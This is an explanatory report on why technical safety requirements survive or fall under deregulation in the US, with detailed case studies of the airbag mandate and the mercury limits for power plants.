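# Which technical safety requirements survive political deregulation, and why

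## How a safety requirement is made, and the ways it can be undone

A technical safety requirement is a legal duty to build, test, monitor or operate something in a specified safer way. Governments that dislike regulation often try to remove their predecessors' requirements, with very uneven results. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The airbag has lasted for decades, although in October 1981 the Reagan administration repealed the rule that would have required car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts.

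Some of that difference comes from legal form. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. The airbag requirement was a rule, meaning a binding regulation that an agency issues under a statute, normally after public notice and comment. Repealing a rule takes much more than a signature. But legal form cannot be the whole explanation, since the Reagan administration did go through the steps of repeal and airbags are still in cars. The airbag requirement also had an anchor, which here means anything that keeps a required practice in place after the government that required it has gone.

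### The forms a requirement can take

The same duty, such as testing a pressure valve every year, can appear in several kinds of document. Who can cancel it, and how quickly, depends on the kind of document. The speeds below are rough, and every row has exceptions.

| Form | Who can undo it | Steps | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | A new act, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate | Years, often never |
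| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Proposal, comment, final repeal, then a lawsuit | One to several years; weeks if Congress uses its fast track |
| Executive order | The president | A signature | The same day |
| Agency guidance | The agency | A notice of withdrawal | Days |
| State law | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | A new act | A legislative session or longer |
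| Local code | The city, county or state that adopted it | An ordinance or a new edition | Months to a few years |
| Contract term | The parties | Renegotiation, or silence at renewal | The length of the contract |
| Private standard | The body that wrote it | A committee vote on a revision | Usually years |

Executive orders and guidance are undone first because nobody outside the executive branch has to agree. A president may generally revoke any earlier president's order, as *Executive Orders*, from Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, explains. Trump revoked the AI order along with many others. OPB's *Trump is signing a flurry of executive orders. Here's how those work* (2025) counts 78 of Joe Biden's executive actions that Trump rescinded within hours of his inauguration. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads a law or means to apply it. Guidance creates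 no new duties, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), an agency can usually withdraw it without consulting the public.

A rule is protected only once it is final. Every recent president who took over from the other party, from Reagan to Biden, froze unfinished rules in his first days. So a rule that an agency has spent five years drafting but has not yet sent for publication is about as easy to undo as an executive order.

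Private bodies of engineers, firms and other interested parties write technical standards called consensus standards. Private bodies also draft building codes called model codes, which gain legal force when a state or city adopts them. No president can repeal either one, though a government can stop citing a standard or decline to adopt a code.

### Repeal by new rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 treats repealing a rule as a form of rulemaking. The agency must publish its proposal, take comments, write a statement of the repeal's basis and purpose, and publish the final result. It must then almost always defend that result in court. This can take years. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says it took six years to remove the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's attempt to limit carbon emissions from power plants.

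Workplace rules are no quicker. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to develop each rule it issued between 1981 and 2010, according to a figure from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule*. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told the magazine that repeal takes "almost as much time as issuing a new standard".

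The lawsuit at the end is usually decided under arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a US court strikes down an agency decision that lacks a reasoned explanation. The judges check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and the serious alternatives and answered the important comments, not whether the repeal is wise. According to *Regulation in Transition* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2019), the Supreme Court also requires an agency that reverses itself to admit that it has changed its position, give good reasons for the new one, and explain why it now disregards the facts behind the old one.

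Safety+Health gives the example of OSHA's limit on silica dust. When OSHA issued the limit, it estimated that the rule would prevent over 600 deaths and over 900 new cases of silicosis, a lung disease, each year. Those findings stay in the record. To remove the limit, OSHA would have to show why they are no longer true, which would be hard if they still are.

Repeal is harder to justify once firms have bought durable equipment to comply with a rule. Davis Noll and Revesz point out that repeal then gives up the rule's future benefits without recovering any of the purchase price. This weakens the cost-benefit case for repeal, and a court is more likely to notice the weakness. Some firms may even oppose repeal, because they have paid to comply and don't want their rivals to avoid the same expense.

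An agency can avoid much of this by arguing that it never had the power to issue the rule. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to find and repeal rules that conflict with any of ten recent Supreme Court decisions. The two that matter most are *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Deregulatory Playbook* describes the strategy as a gamble in which an agency may well lose in court, but if it wins, no later administration can bring the rule back without Congress.

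The courts may be partly accepting this argument. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules, excused an agency's thin explanation because the judges agreed with its new reading of the law. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, suspect that the decision applies only where the law leaves the agency no choice.

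### The quicker tools

An administration in a hurry has other means, and most of them have had heavier use since January 2025.

The mildest way to undo a requirement is to postpone the date by which firms must comply, leaving the rest of the rule alone. Changing the date legally amends the rule, so it should go through notice and comment, but an agency may skip them if it has "good cause". In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed good cause and postponed deadlines for controlling methane at oil and gas sites, with immediate effect. Environmental groups sued, but in December the EPA replaced the July measure with a final version. The court dismissed the suit as moot without deciding whether the July measure had been lawful, and the groups had to start again with a challenge to the December version. Hart-Curran and Kranz conclude that, in general, the administration can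 get its way in practice simply by acting first, though in a parallel case about steel mills the court has not dismissed either challenge.

The most thorough way to undo a rule is for Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets both houses strike out a recent rule by simple majority, with the president's signature and no filibuster in the Senate. Congress has about 60 of its working days to do this, and a new Congress gets a fresh window for rules the old administration issued in its last months. A cancelled rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorises it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) puts the total at 43 cancelled rules. The Congress that began in 2025 cancelled 23 of them, more than in all the earlier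 years together.

The act's reach has also grown. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) examines the 22 resolutions that Trump signed in 2025, 18 of them on environmental matters. Thirteen followed the usual procedure. The other nine overturned actions that agencies had never sent to Congress because they did not consider them rules at the time. Six of these were plans for managing federal land, the oldest from 2022. By the same reasoning, Congress could overturn actions from as far back as 1996.

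Timing still protected many rules. The Biden administration finished its most important ones early in 2024, before the window in which Congress could cancel them opened that August. Advocacy groups had sued to force agencies to issue rules by a deadline, but five of those rules came out inside the window. Congress cancelled them, and the agencies now have trouble issuing anything similar.

A new administration also inherits lawsuits over its predecessor's rules, often brought by industry. It can ask the court for an abeyance, an order that puts the case on hold while the agency reconsiders the rule. The hold delays a judgment that might uphold the rule, and if the court has already blocked the rule, it stays blocked in the meantime. The first Trump administration used abeyances far more than earlier administrations had.

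The second Trump administration has gone further and asked courts to strike down rules that the government had been defending. It did this in November 2025 with a 2024 EPA rule on soot, nearly a year after the EPA's own lawyers had argued for the rule in court. The D.C. Circuit refused in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The rule remained law, but the EPA had not been carrying it out. A month later, a court gave the agency until early 2027 to put the standard into effect and name the areas that breach it (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*).

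An exemption excuses particular firms from a rule that stays in force. The Clean Air Act allows the president to exempt a plant for two years if the technology to comply is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. No president had used this power before 2025. For *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of emails in which executives asked for exemptions, and counted more than 180 approvals. By October 2026, 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico had received exemptions, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026).

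The administration seems to have read the condition about technology loosely in its treatment of coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. In July 2025 the EPA delayed new emission limits for the ovens, saying the limits were infeasible. In the autumn it withdrew the delay, saying it did not expect firms to face significant immediate difficulty. In November the president exempted every coke oven in the country on the grounds that the limits required unproven technology. Environmental groups have sued, and the government argues that courts have essentially no power to review the president's finding.

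An agency can stop enforcing a rule without announcing it, by ending inspections or no longer bringing cases. Cutting staff has much the same effect, and so does cutting penalties, because a small enough fine makes compliance effectively optional. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a particular rule. The rule remains in force during the ban, which normally lapses with the budget year. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes a broad retreat from enforcement at the EPA, and *DOJ’s Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say* (Drugmand, 2026) reports similar complaints about the Justice Department.

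A firm that relies on such a retreat takes a risk, because its legal duty has not changed, as Brookings warns, and the next administration may enforce it. Some statutes also let private parties sue. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued the company SpaceXAI, accusing it of breaking the Clean Air Act with its smokestacks. In October 2026 a judge rejected the administration's attempt to have the suit dismissed (Planetizen, *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations*, 2026).

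The last way to undo a requirement is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. This matters because states often keep requirements that the federal government has dropped. The Clean Air Act, for instance, generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but California may set stricter ones if the EPA grants it a waiver. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three such waivers, although both the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that a waiver is not a rule under that Act. A federal judge has since ruled against an EPA move that would let Congress cancel California's waivers this way, as Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* reports.

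Agencies have not used every tool the White House gave them. An April 2025 order required 11 agencies to add expiry dates to potentially all of their rules under certain statutes. About a year into the administration, Just Security found that two had responded. One listed 53 largely obsolete rules, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decided to keep most of its rules. The White House also told agencies to repeal "unlawful" rules without public comment, but many of the largest repeals have gone through the usual comment process.

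### Text, enforcement and practice

A safety requirement can survive in three separate senses. The rule may still be legally in effect, someone may still enforce it, and firms may still do what it requires.

Suppose a federal rule requires grain mills to fit spark detectors to their conveyors and test them every month. There are 200 mills, and 20 inspectors who together visit each mill once a year. A new administration keeps the rule but dismisses 18 of the inspectors, so the rule is still law but is barely enforced. At 120 of the mills, testing continues because the insurer asks for the test log before renewing the fire policy. The other 80 stop testing. They leave their detectors in place because removing them would cost money, but after a couple of years nobody knows which ones work. If the agency then repeals the rule as well, the 120 mills keep testing because their insurers still ask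 for the logs.

Only part of the practice survived at the 80 mills, which kept their detectors but stopped the monthly tests. A detector stays up through inertia once it is bought, but a test takes someone an hour every month and continues only if somebody still wants it done.

In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule that limited the flow of water through showerheads with several nozzles. It acted one week after the president ordered the repeal and took no public comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz found no lawsuit over the repeal, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the limit.

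### The candidate anchors and the choice of cases

In the invented example the anchor was an insurer, which can make a practice a condition of cover or charge more where it is missing. A court can also act as an anchor by striking down a repeal or by entering a consent decree. A consent decree is a settlement that the court issues as its own order, so changing it requires the judge's approval. A large buyer, often the government, can refuse products that lack the safety feature.

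Consensus standards and model codes can keep a practice in the documents that engineers and builders work from. They may also influence the standard of care, which is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm when deciding whether the firm was negligent. A statute can limit an agency's discretion, most strictly through an anti-backsliding clause, which forbids the agency to weaken a standard it has set. Another factor is sunk compliance cost, the money already spent on meeting a requirement, which firms do not get back if the requirement is repealed. Several of these factors may apply to the same requirement, which makes it hard to tell which of them kept it in place.

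The seven cases that test these anchors come from American environmental, building and product-safety law. Each involves a requirement that faced a real attempt at removal, or a lapse, because a rule that nobody has attacked gives little evidence of what keeps it in place. The cases include requirements that were lost in whole or in part, since a list of survivors alone would mislead. If insurers had supported every requirement that lasted, for example, their support might look decisive even if they had also supported several that disappeared. The seven are not a random sample, so they can show how an anchor holds or fails, but not how often.

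## Airbags: a repealed rule revived by insurers, a court and a government fleet order

American cars have had to carry seat belts since the late 1960s, but for years most people did not wear them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that writes car safety rules, therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The two kinds were airbags, which inflate from the steering wheel or dashboard in a crash, and automatic belts, which are fixed to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes.

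NHTSA first required full passive protection in 1972, starting with cars built in 1975. The agency issued about 60 notices as it imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the requirement, according to the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). As a stopgap, makers could fit cars built from August 1973 with ordinary belts and an ignition interlock instead of passive protection. The interlock kept the car from starting until the front occupants buckled up. Most makers chose it, and drivers hated it. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire as a Violation of Personal Freedom* (Roos, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who says Congress got more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the firing of the Watergate prosecutor.

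In 1974 Congress forbade NHTSA to require the seat-belt interlock or even to accept it as a way of complying. It also gave itself a veto over any future standard that makers could meet with something other than seat belts. Congress did this even though the interlock was cheap and already in new cars. Drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they started the car, whereas most people never see their airbag.

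The episode made officials nervous for a decade. In 1976 the Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor under President Carter, Brock Adams, disagreed and issued a new rule in 1977. It required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Congress did not veto the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it.

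### The repeal

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when American carmakers were losing sales and laying off workers. In April it postponed the rule by a year, as part of a package easing 35 air quality and safety rules. The department itself estimated that the delay would cause between 75 and 490 extra deaths. On the same day it proposed to reconsider the whole rule, and in October Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, repealed it.

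Peck based his case on what carmakers planned to install, and did not argue that airbags failed to work. In 1977 NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would detach easily. Once detached, an automatic belt would be no better than an ordinary belt that the driver had to remember to fasten. The agency concluded that it could not reliably predict any significant rise in belt use, and that the rule did not justify its cost of about $1 billion a year. It also feared a public backlash like the one over the interlock.

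The weakness in this argument is that it excused the industry altogether because the industry had chosen the poorest way of complying. Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under Carter, had made this objection at a congressional hearing that spring. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that General Motors and Chrysler had suggested essentially the same rationale the agency used, and that several of Peck's senior staff told him they disagreed with it.

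### Why the insurers sued

Car insurers pay for crash injuries, so they stood to save money if the rule worked. Allstate had campaigned for airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the new administration. State Farm, the largest car insurer, led the lawsuit. Its general counsel had persuaded the chief executive to sue by citing both the lives at stake and the savings for the company. A trade body, the National Association of Independent Insurers, joined the case.

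The insurers had already paid William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and former adviser to Carter, to compare the costs and benefits of the government's options. He found that the one-year delay would cost the country about five times what it saved, for a net loss of more than $200 million, and that a general rollback would lose about $4.5 billion. At a hearing in August 1981, he presented a newer estimate of the standard's net benefit, $2.5 billion.

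NHTSA studied these figures closely, and by August, Albaum writes, its analysis differed significantly from Nordhaus's only on how many people would use automatic belts. Nordhaus assumed that 60% of people in cars with the belts would use them, while the agency thought the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. Albaum is not neutral, since he had been an officer of an insurer that backed airbags and sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' research body. But two economists without a sponsor, Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski, also found large benefits from automatic belts. Grabowski told the agency that there would still be some benefit if people used them only 15% to 20% more than manual ones. The two economists found almost no net benefit from airbags, because airbags cost so much.

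One weakness in the insurers' case was that State Farm gave no discount to drivers whose cars had airbags, because it based discounts on actual claims and had too few to go on. The government's lawyers pointed out that this looked much like NHTSA's own uncertainty. State Farm replied that it expected lower losses but could not yet say how much lower, and that other insurers already gave discounts. When the rule was most vulnerable, then, the largest car insurer helped it through a lawsuit rather than through the price of its policies.

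### What the Supreme Court decided

A federal appeals court ruled for the insurers in June 1982, and the Supreme Court did so a year later, on narrower grounds.

The Court applied full arbitrary-and-capricious review to the repeal, rejecting the carmakers' argument that it should be treated as leniently as a decision not to make a rule in the first place. The 1966 law behind the standard provides the same judicial review for orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard. A repeal also reverses a judgment that the agency has already made on evidence, so the agency must give a reasoned explanation for the change.

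All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. The agency still accepted that airbags worked, so if detachable belts were the problem, the logical remedy was to stop accepting those belts and require airbags. NHTSA might have had good reasons not to do that, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed the option. The lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons in court, but judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. The Court did not require agencies to examine every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider this one because the existing standard already allowed airbags and the agency had already found them effective.

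The justices split five to four on belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked a difference between a detached automatic belt and an ordinary one. Once reattached, the automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it again, so inertia favours its use. The majority also found that the agency had failed to consider separately a non-detachable belt that spools out to let people escape. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. He added that a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise its rules.

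The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration rather than reinstating the rule, and the agency remained free to repeal the rule again if it could explain why. In September 1983 NHTSA suspended the rule for another year while it reconsidered, although Roos describes the justices as voting to enforce it. A White House aide told a trade magazine that the administration would fight "all the way".

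Officials from the time disagree about how much the ruling constrained the administration. James Burnley, then the Transportation Department's general counsel, told Albaum that the hurdles were too high for even a better-written repeal to succeed. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed regulations at the White House budget office, was not convinced. The ruling probably mattered most because it gave the decision to new people who had time to reconsider it. By then car sales were recovering and Peck had resigned.

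### Dole's rule and its trapdoor

Elizabeth Dole, who became Transportation Secretary in early 1983, thought airbags were a good safety device and wanted them on the road. Her July 1984 rule restored the passive-restraint requirement in much the same form as in 1977. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in 1987, each maker had to fit passive restraints in 10% of the cars it built after 1 September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989.

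Makers could still use detachable belts, but the rule gave them a reason to prefer airbags. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars toward the quota. A firm building 100,000 cars in the first year could meet its quota with 10,000 cars that had automatic belts or about 6,700 that had driver airbags.

The rule also had a clause, which its critics called the trapdoor, that would end the whole requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed laws making people wear seat belts by 1 April 1989. The laws had to meet set criteria, including a fine of at least $25. Carmakers founded a group, Traffic Safety Now, to lobby for such laws.

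Insurers and safety groups also wanted belt laws, but they lobbied for versions that failed at least one of the criteria, so that the laws would not count towards the total. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing an injured person's damages for not wearing a belt, although the criteria called for laws that allowed such reductions. California's law would cease to apply if the department ever counted it, under a clause that State Farm's own law firm had brought into the negotiations.

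By March 1987, according to the Justice Department, belt laws covered about 70% of the population. That was enough to cancel the rule if all the laws had qualified, but many did not. The deadline passed, and the rule took full effect for the 1990 model year. The insurers' work in the state legislatures may have helped the rule as much as their Supreme Court case did. But many of the laws they helped to shape let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, which made the laws less effective.

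Insurers had meanwhile gone back to court, together with state insurance commissioners and New York State, and lost. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit declined to rule on the provision that would cancel the requirement if enough states passed qualifying belt laws, because that might never happen. New York also argued that Dole should have required airbags, or at least belts that did not detach. Applying the same kind of review that had defeated the repeal, the court rejected this argument because she had considered both options and explained her choice. The judges noted that the belt laws passed so far, in states with half the population, did not seem to meet the criteria. They said the challengers could return if the department relaxed the criteria to count those laws.

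### The government as a customer

Dole's rule did not guarantee that anyone would make airbags, because automatic belts were cheaper. By 1981 the suppliers were already disappearing for lack of orders. Peck, who had always said he believed in airbags and objected only to the mandate, helped save them. After the repeal he asked the American carmakers to offer airbags voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler were not interested, but Ford was still paying for an idle pilot plant. Peck and Ford's head of safety engineering, Roger Maugh, worked out a plan for the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's cars, to invite bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags.

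Ford won the order and supplied Tempos from the 1985 model year. The airbags added an estimated $1,050 to the price of each car, according to the GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), so the government paid a little over $5 million extra. NHTSA also paid to fit airbags to several hundred police cars. The GAO warned that the projects were too small to show statistically whether airbags reduced deaths and injuries. The projects could show whether a carmaker could produce airbags in volume, whether the bags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them.

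The results were good on those terms. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, covers the original cars, 1,800 more Tempos that the government bought and 539 police cars, which together had travelled about 315 million miles. Airbags inflated in 167 crashes, in which 14 drivers had moderate or serious injuries and none had worse. No airbag failed to inflate when it should have, and two inflated by mistake, both in parked, empty cars. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the bag could inflate.

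These figures have no comparison group. They also cover only driver airbags, so they could not have revealed the danger that passenger airbags later posed to children.

Ford hoped that orders from private fleets would raise production to 35,000 cars, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader helped find buyers. Ford offered ordinary customers the airbag as an option on the 1986 Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz, for more than $800, but had sold only 1,453 by May 1987. Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. That may be a slight overstatement, because Mercedes-Benz was selling out of its optional airbags by 1984. But those were luxury cars, and for a time the federal order was Ford's main reason to put airbags in a cheap car.

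### From option to standard equipment

In 1986 Ford told NHTSA that it could not solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags while also fitting passive restraints across its whole range. It asked that cars with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt count as fully compliant after the phase-in ended. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported the request, and the department allowed this until September 1993. Claybrook opposed the change as a concession to Ford's profits. The change made airbags much easier to adopt, because makers no longer had to engineer the difficult passenger side at the same time.

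Insurers began to offer larger discounts in April 1988. State Farm stopped waiting for claims data and gave a 20% discount for a driver airbag, while another insurer, USAA, paid policyholders $300 if they bought airbags as an option. The discounts can explain only part of the spread of airbags that followed, since Ford and General Motors had already announced plans to install them in large numbers.

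In May 1988 Chrysler became the first American maker to commit to airbags as standard equipment. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought them bitterly as president of Ford in the 1970s. Ford made a similar announcement the next month. New cars with driver airbags went from about 500,000 in the 1989 model year to 2.3 million in 1990. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away, which Chrysler advertised heavily. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) found that airbag costs fell sharply as production grew, and that the industry had tended to overestimate them, sometimes deliberately.

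Two economists, Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston, argued in 1995 that consumer demand had driven the spread of airbags, and they questioned whether safety regulation had much social value. Demand does seem to explain how quickly airbags spread after 1989, since manufacturers could have met the rule with belts instead, but it doesn't explain why airbags were on the market at all. The same customers had ignored Ford's airbags in 1987, when the rule still covered only a minority of each manufacturer's cars. Airbags later spread through Europe without a mandate, but only after Americans had bought them in large numbers and Europeans had heard reports of lives saved.

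Congress acted after most of this had happened. In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a transport law that required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. The carmakers' association objected to naming a technology in law, but not to the aim, and the insurers took no position. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models already had airbags. The law probably had little effect on how makers equipped cars, but it stopped them from going back to belts alone and stopped NHTSA from repealing the requirement.

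### Deaths from airbags

By June 1998 NHTSA had linked 105 deaths to airbags, a more serious problem for the requirement than unpopularity. Most of the deaths were in low-speed crashes that people would normally survive. Forty were drivers and 65 were passengers, and all but four of the passengers were babies or children. Most of the children were not wearing belts, and most of the babies were in rear-facing seats, directly in front of the bag. The bags inflated with great force because the federal test required them to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30-mile-per-hour crash.

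General Motors had warned of the risk to children in 1979, and NHTSA under Claybrook had called the problem very narrow, but for some years passenger airbags killed more children than they saved. Airbags also saved fewer people overall than the government had promised. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that airbags alone would cut deaths by 20% to 40%, but in 2001 it put the reduction for drivers at 14%. Over the longer run, airbags still saved far more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated that they had saved nearly 14,000 lives by January 2004.

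Officials worried that the public would demand an end to airbags, as it had with the interlock. NHTSA let carmakers make airbags less forceful starting with the 1998 model year and allowed some owners to install off switches, while a national campaign told parents to put children in the back seat. In 1998, Congress ordered better airbags. Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to six in 2002.

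Congress could have repealed its own mandate, so the statute alone does not explain why the airbag survived when the interlock had not in 1974. By 1998 about 75 million vehicles had driver airbags, many buyers wanted them, and carmakers had joined insurers in defending them. Engineers could also fix the problem without removing the airbag, whereas the interlock annoyed people even when it worked as designed.

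### The lawsuits that the federal rule blocked

Lawsuits over injuries in cars without airbags might have given carmakers another reason to install them. In 1983, Allstate's general counsel predicted that such lawsuits alone might be enough to make carmakers do so. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred these claims for cars built before airbags became compulsory. The Insurance Journal reported that the plaintiff, a woman in Washington, D.C., suffered serious head injuries when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She argued that the car was defective because it had no driver airbag.

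The Court ruled against her by five votes to four. Dole's rule had deliberately given makers a choice of restraints and several years to introduce them, and a state-law duty to fit an airbag would have taken that choice away. The federal rule therefore preempted her claim. If the rule had set only a minimum standard, her suit might have survived.

By 2000 federal law required airbags in every new car, so the decision did not remove them from any. Carmakers in the 1980s could not have known that such suits would fail. Maugh recalled that Ford had decided it must keep people restrained in its cars or face endless trouble "in litigation and the public's perception of us". The threat of lawsuits may therefore have helped to bring in airbags years before the Court ruled against such suits.

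## Mercury controls at coal plants: limits that industry had already paid to meet

When the first Trump administration attacked the legal basis of the mercury limits in 2018, coal plants had already installed the controls, and many were still collecting the cost from their customers. By contrast, most carmakers had not yet fitted the required equipment when the Reagan administration repealed the airbag rule.

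The limits come from the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards (MATS), which the EPA issued in February 2012 for coal- and oil-fired generating units of more than 25 megawatts. Burning coal releases acid gases, metals such as arsenic and lead, and mercury, which builds up in fish and can harm children's brains before birth. As the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) explains, the rule limits mercury directly and uses hydrogen chloride as a stand-in for the acid gases. It also limits filterable particles, because the other metals mostly leave the chimney as part of them.

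The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a later notice with the same title, lists the usual equipment. Electrostatic precipitators charge particles and pull them onto plates, while fabric filters catch them in large bags. Scrubbers remove acid gases by exposing the exhaust to an alkaline material. For mercury, many plants blow activated carbon into the exhaust. The mercury sticks to the carbon, which the particle controls then collect.

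Plants had to comply by April 2015, though many got an extra year. The EPA had expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year but later concluded that the actual cost was probably much lower, because plants installed fewer controls than projected and paid less for them. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, put the industry's total investment at more than $18 billion.

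According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), mercury emissions from coal plants in 2021 were 90% lower than before the rule. Since 2010, emissions of acid gases have fallen by more than 96% and those of the other metals by more than 81%. Some of the reduction came from plants that closed instead of installing controls.

Most of the spending came before the courts had settled whether the rule was lawful. In June 2015, two months after the main deadline, the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate power plants. Neither the Supreme Court nor the D.C. Circuit cancelled the limits while the EPA redid its analysis. Gina McCarthy, then head of the agency, said that most plants had already chosen a way to comply and invested in it. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, quotes her remark as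 evidence that the rule's legality made no difference to its effects. The complaint has some force, since finding a rule faulty doesn't make it easier to recover the money spent complying with it.

### The finding withdrawn in 2020

The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to limit toxic emissions from power plants only if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary". The agency made this finding in 2000, repeated it in 2012, and reaffirmed it in 2016 after considering costs. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2020.

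The EPA based the withdrawal on a narrower count of benefits. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the agency compared costs of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion a year with benefits of only $4 million to $6 million. The Obama administration had put the benefits at up to $90 billion a year. Most of those benefits came from cuts in fine particles and other pollutants that the rule did not directly target but that the same equipment removes.

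The EPA decided that the limits were not justified but left all of them in force. Its head, Andrew Wheeler, said that mercury emissions would not increase.

Utilities opposed even this step. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records that the Edison Electric Institute, other trade groups and several unions wrote to the EPA in July 2018 asking it to leave the rule in place, since every plant had complied. In March 2019 trade groups and unions wrote again, warning that the proposed withdrawal could jeopardize "the recovery of these sunk costs."

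That warning reflects the way many utilities get paid. In much of the country a utility is a local monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices. The utility pays for a scrubber up front and recovers the cost through customers' bills over many years, plus a return for its investors. Suppose a scrubber costs $300 million and the commission spreads the charge evenly over 20 years. After five years the utility is still owed $225 million. Whenever it applies for new rates, consumer advocates and large industrial customers can object to the charge, and the utility's easiest reply is that federal law requires the scrubber.

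The risk to cost recovery was probably smaller than the letters suggested. Commissions generally judge an investment by what the utility knew at the time, so a later repeal should not by itself make it improper to charge customers for the controls. But a utility gains nothing from reopening that question. When the EPA completed the withdrawal in April 2020, the Edison Electric Institute complained of "new uncertainty and risk" for companies still recovering their costs.

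Owners of plants that sell power in competitive markets have no commission to repay them for the controls, but they had a different reason to want the limits kept. A rival that stopped running its controls could undercut them.

### Why power plants stay on the list

The EPA gave a legal reason for keeping the limits in place. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must keep a list of industries whose toxic emissions it regulates, and it added power plants in 2000. It can remove an industry only by finding that the health and environmental effects of that industry's emissions fall below set thresholds.

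The George W. Bush administration tried to avoid that test. In 2005 it reversed the "appropriate and necessary" finding, took power plants off the list and issued a weaker substitute rule that let plants trade mercury allowances. In *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit struck down both the removal and the trading rule because the EPA had not made the findings the Act requires.

In 2020 the EPA accepted that the decision still bound it. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Mercury and Air Toxics Regulations* (2020) quotes the agency as saying it was "extremely unlikely" that any administrator could lawfully remove power plants from the list, because the estimated cancer risk was too high. The limits had to remain in place as long as power plants were on the list.

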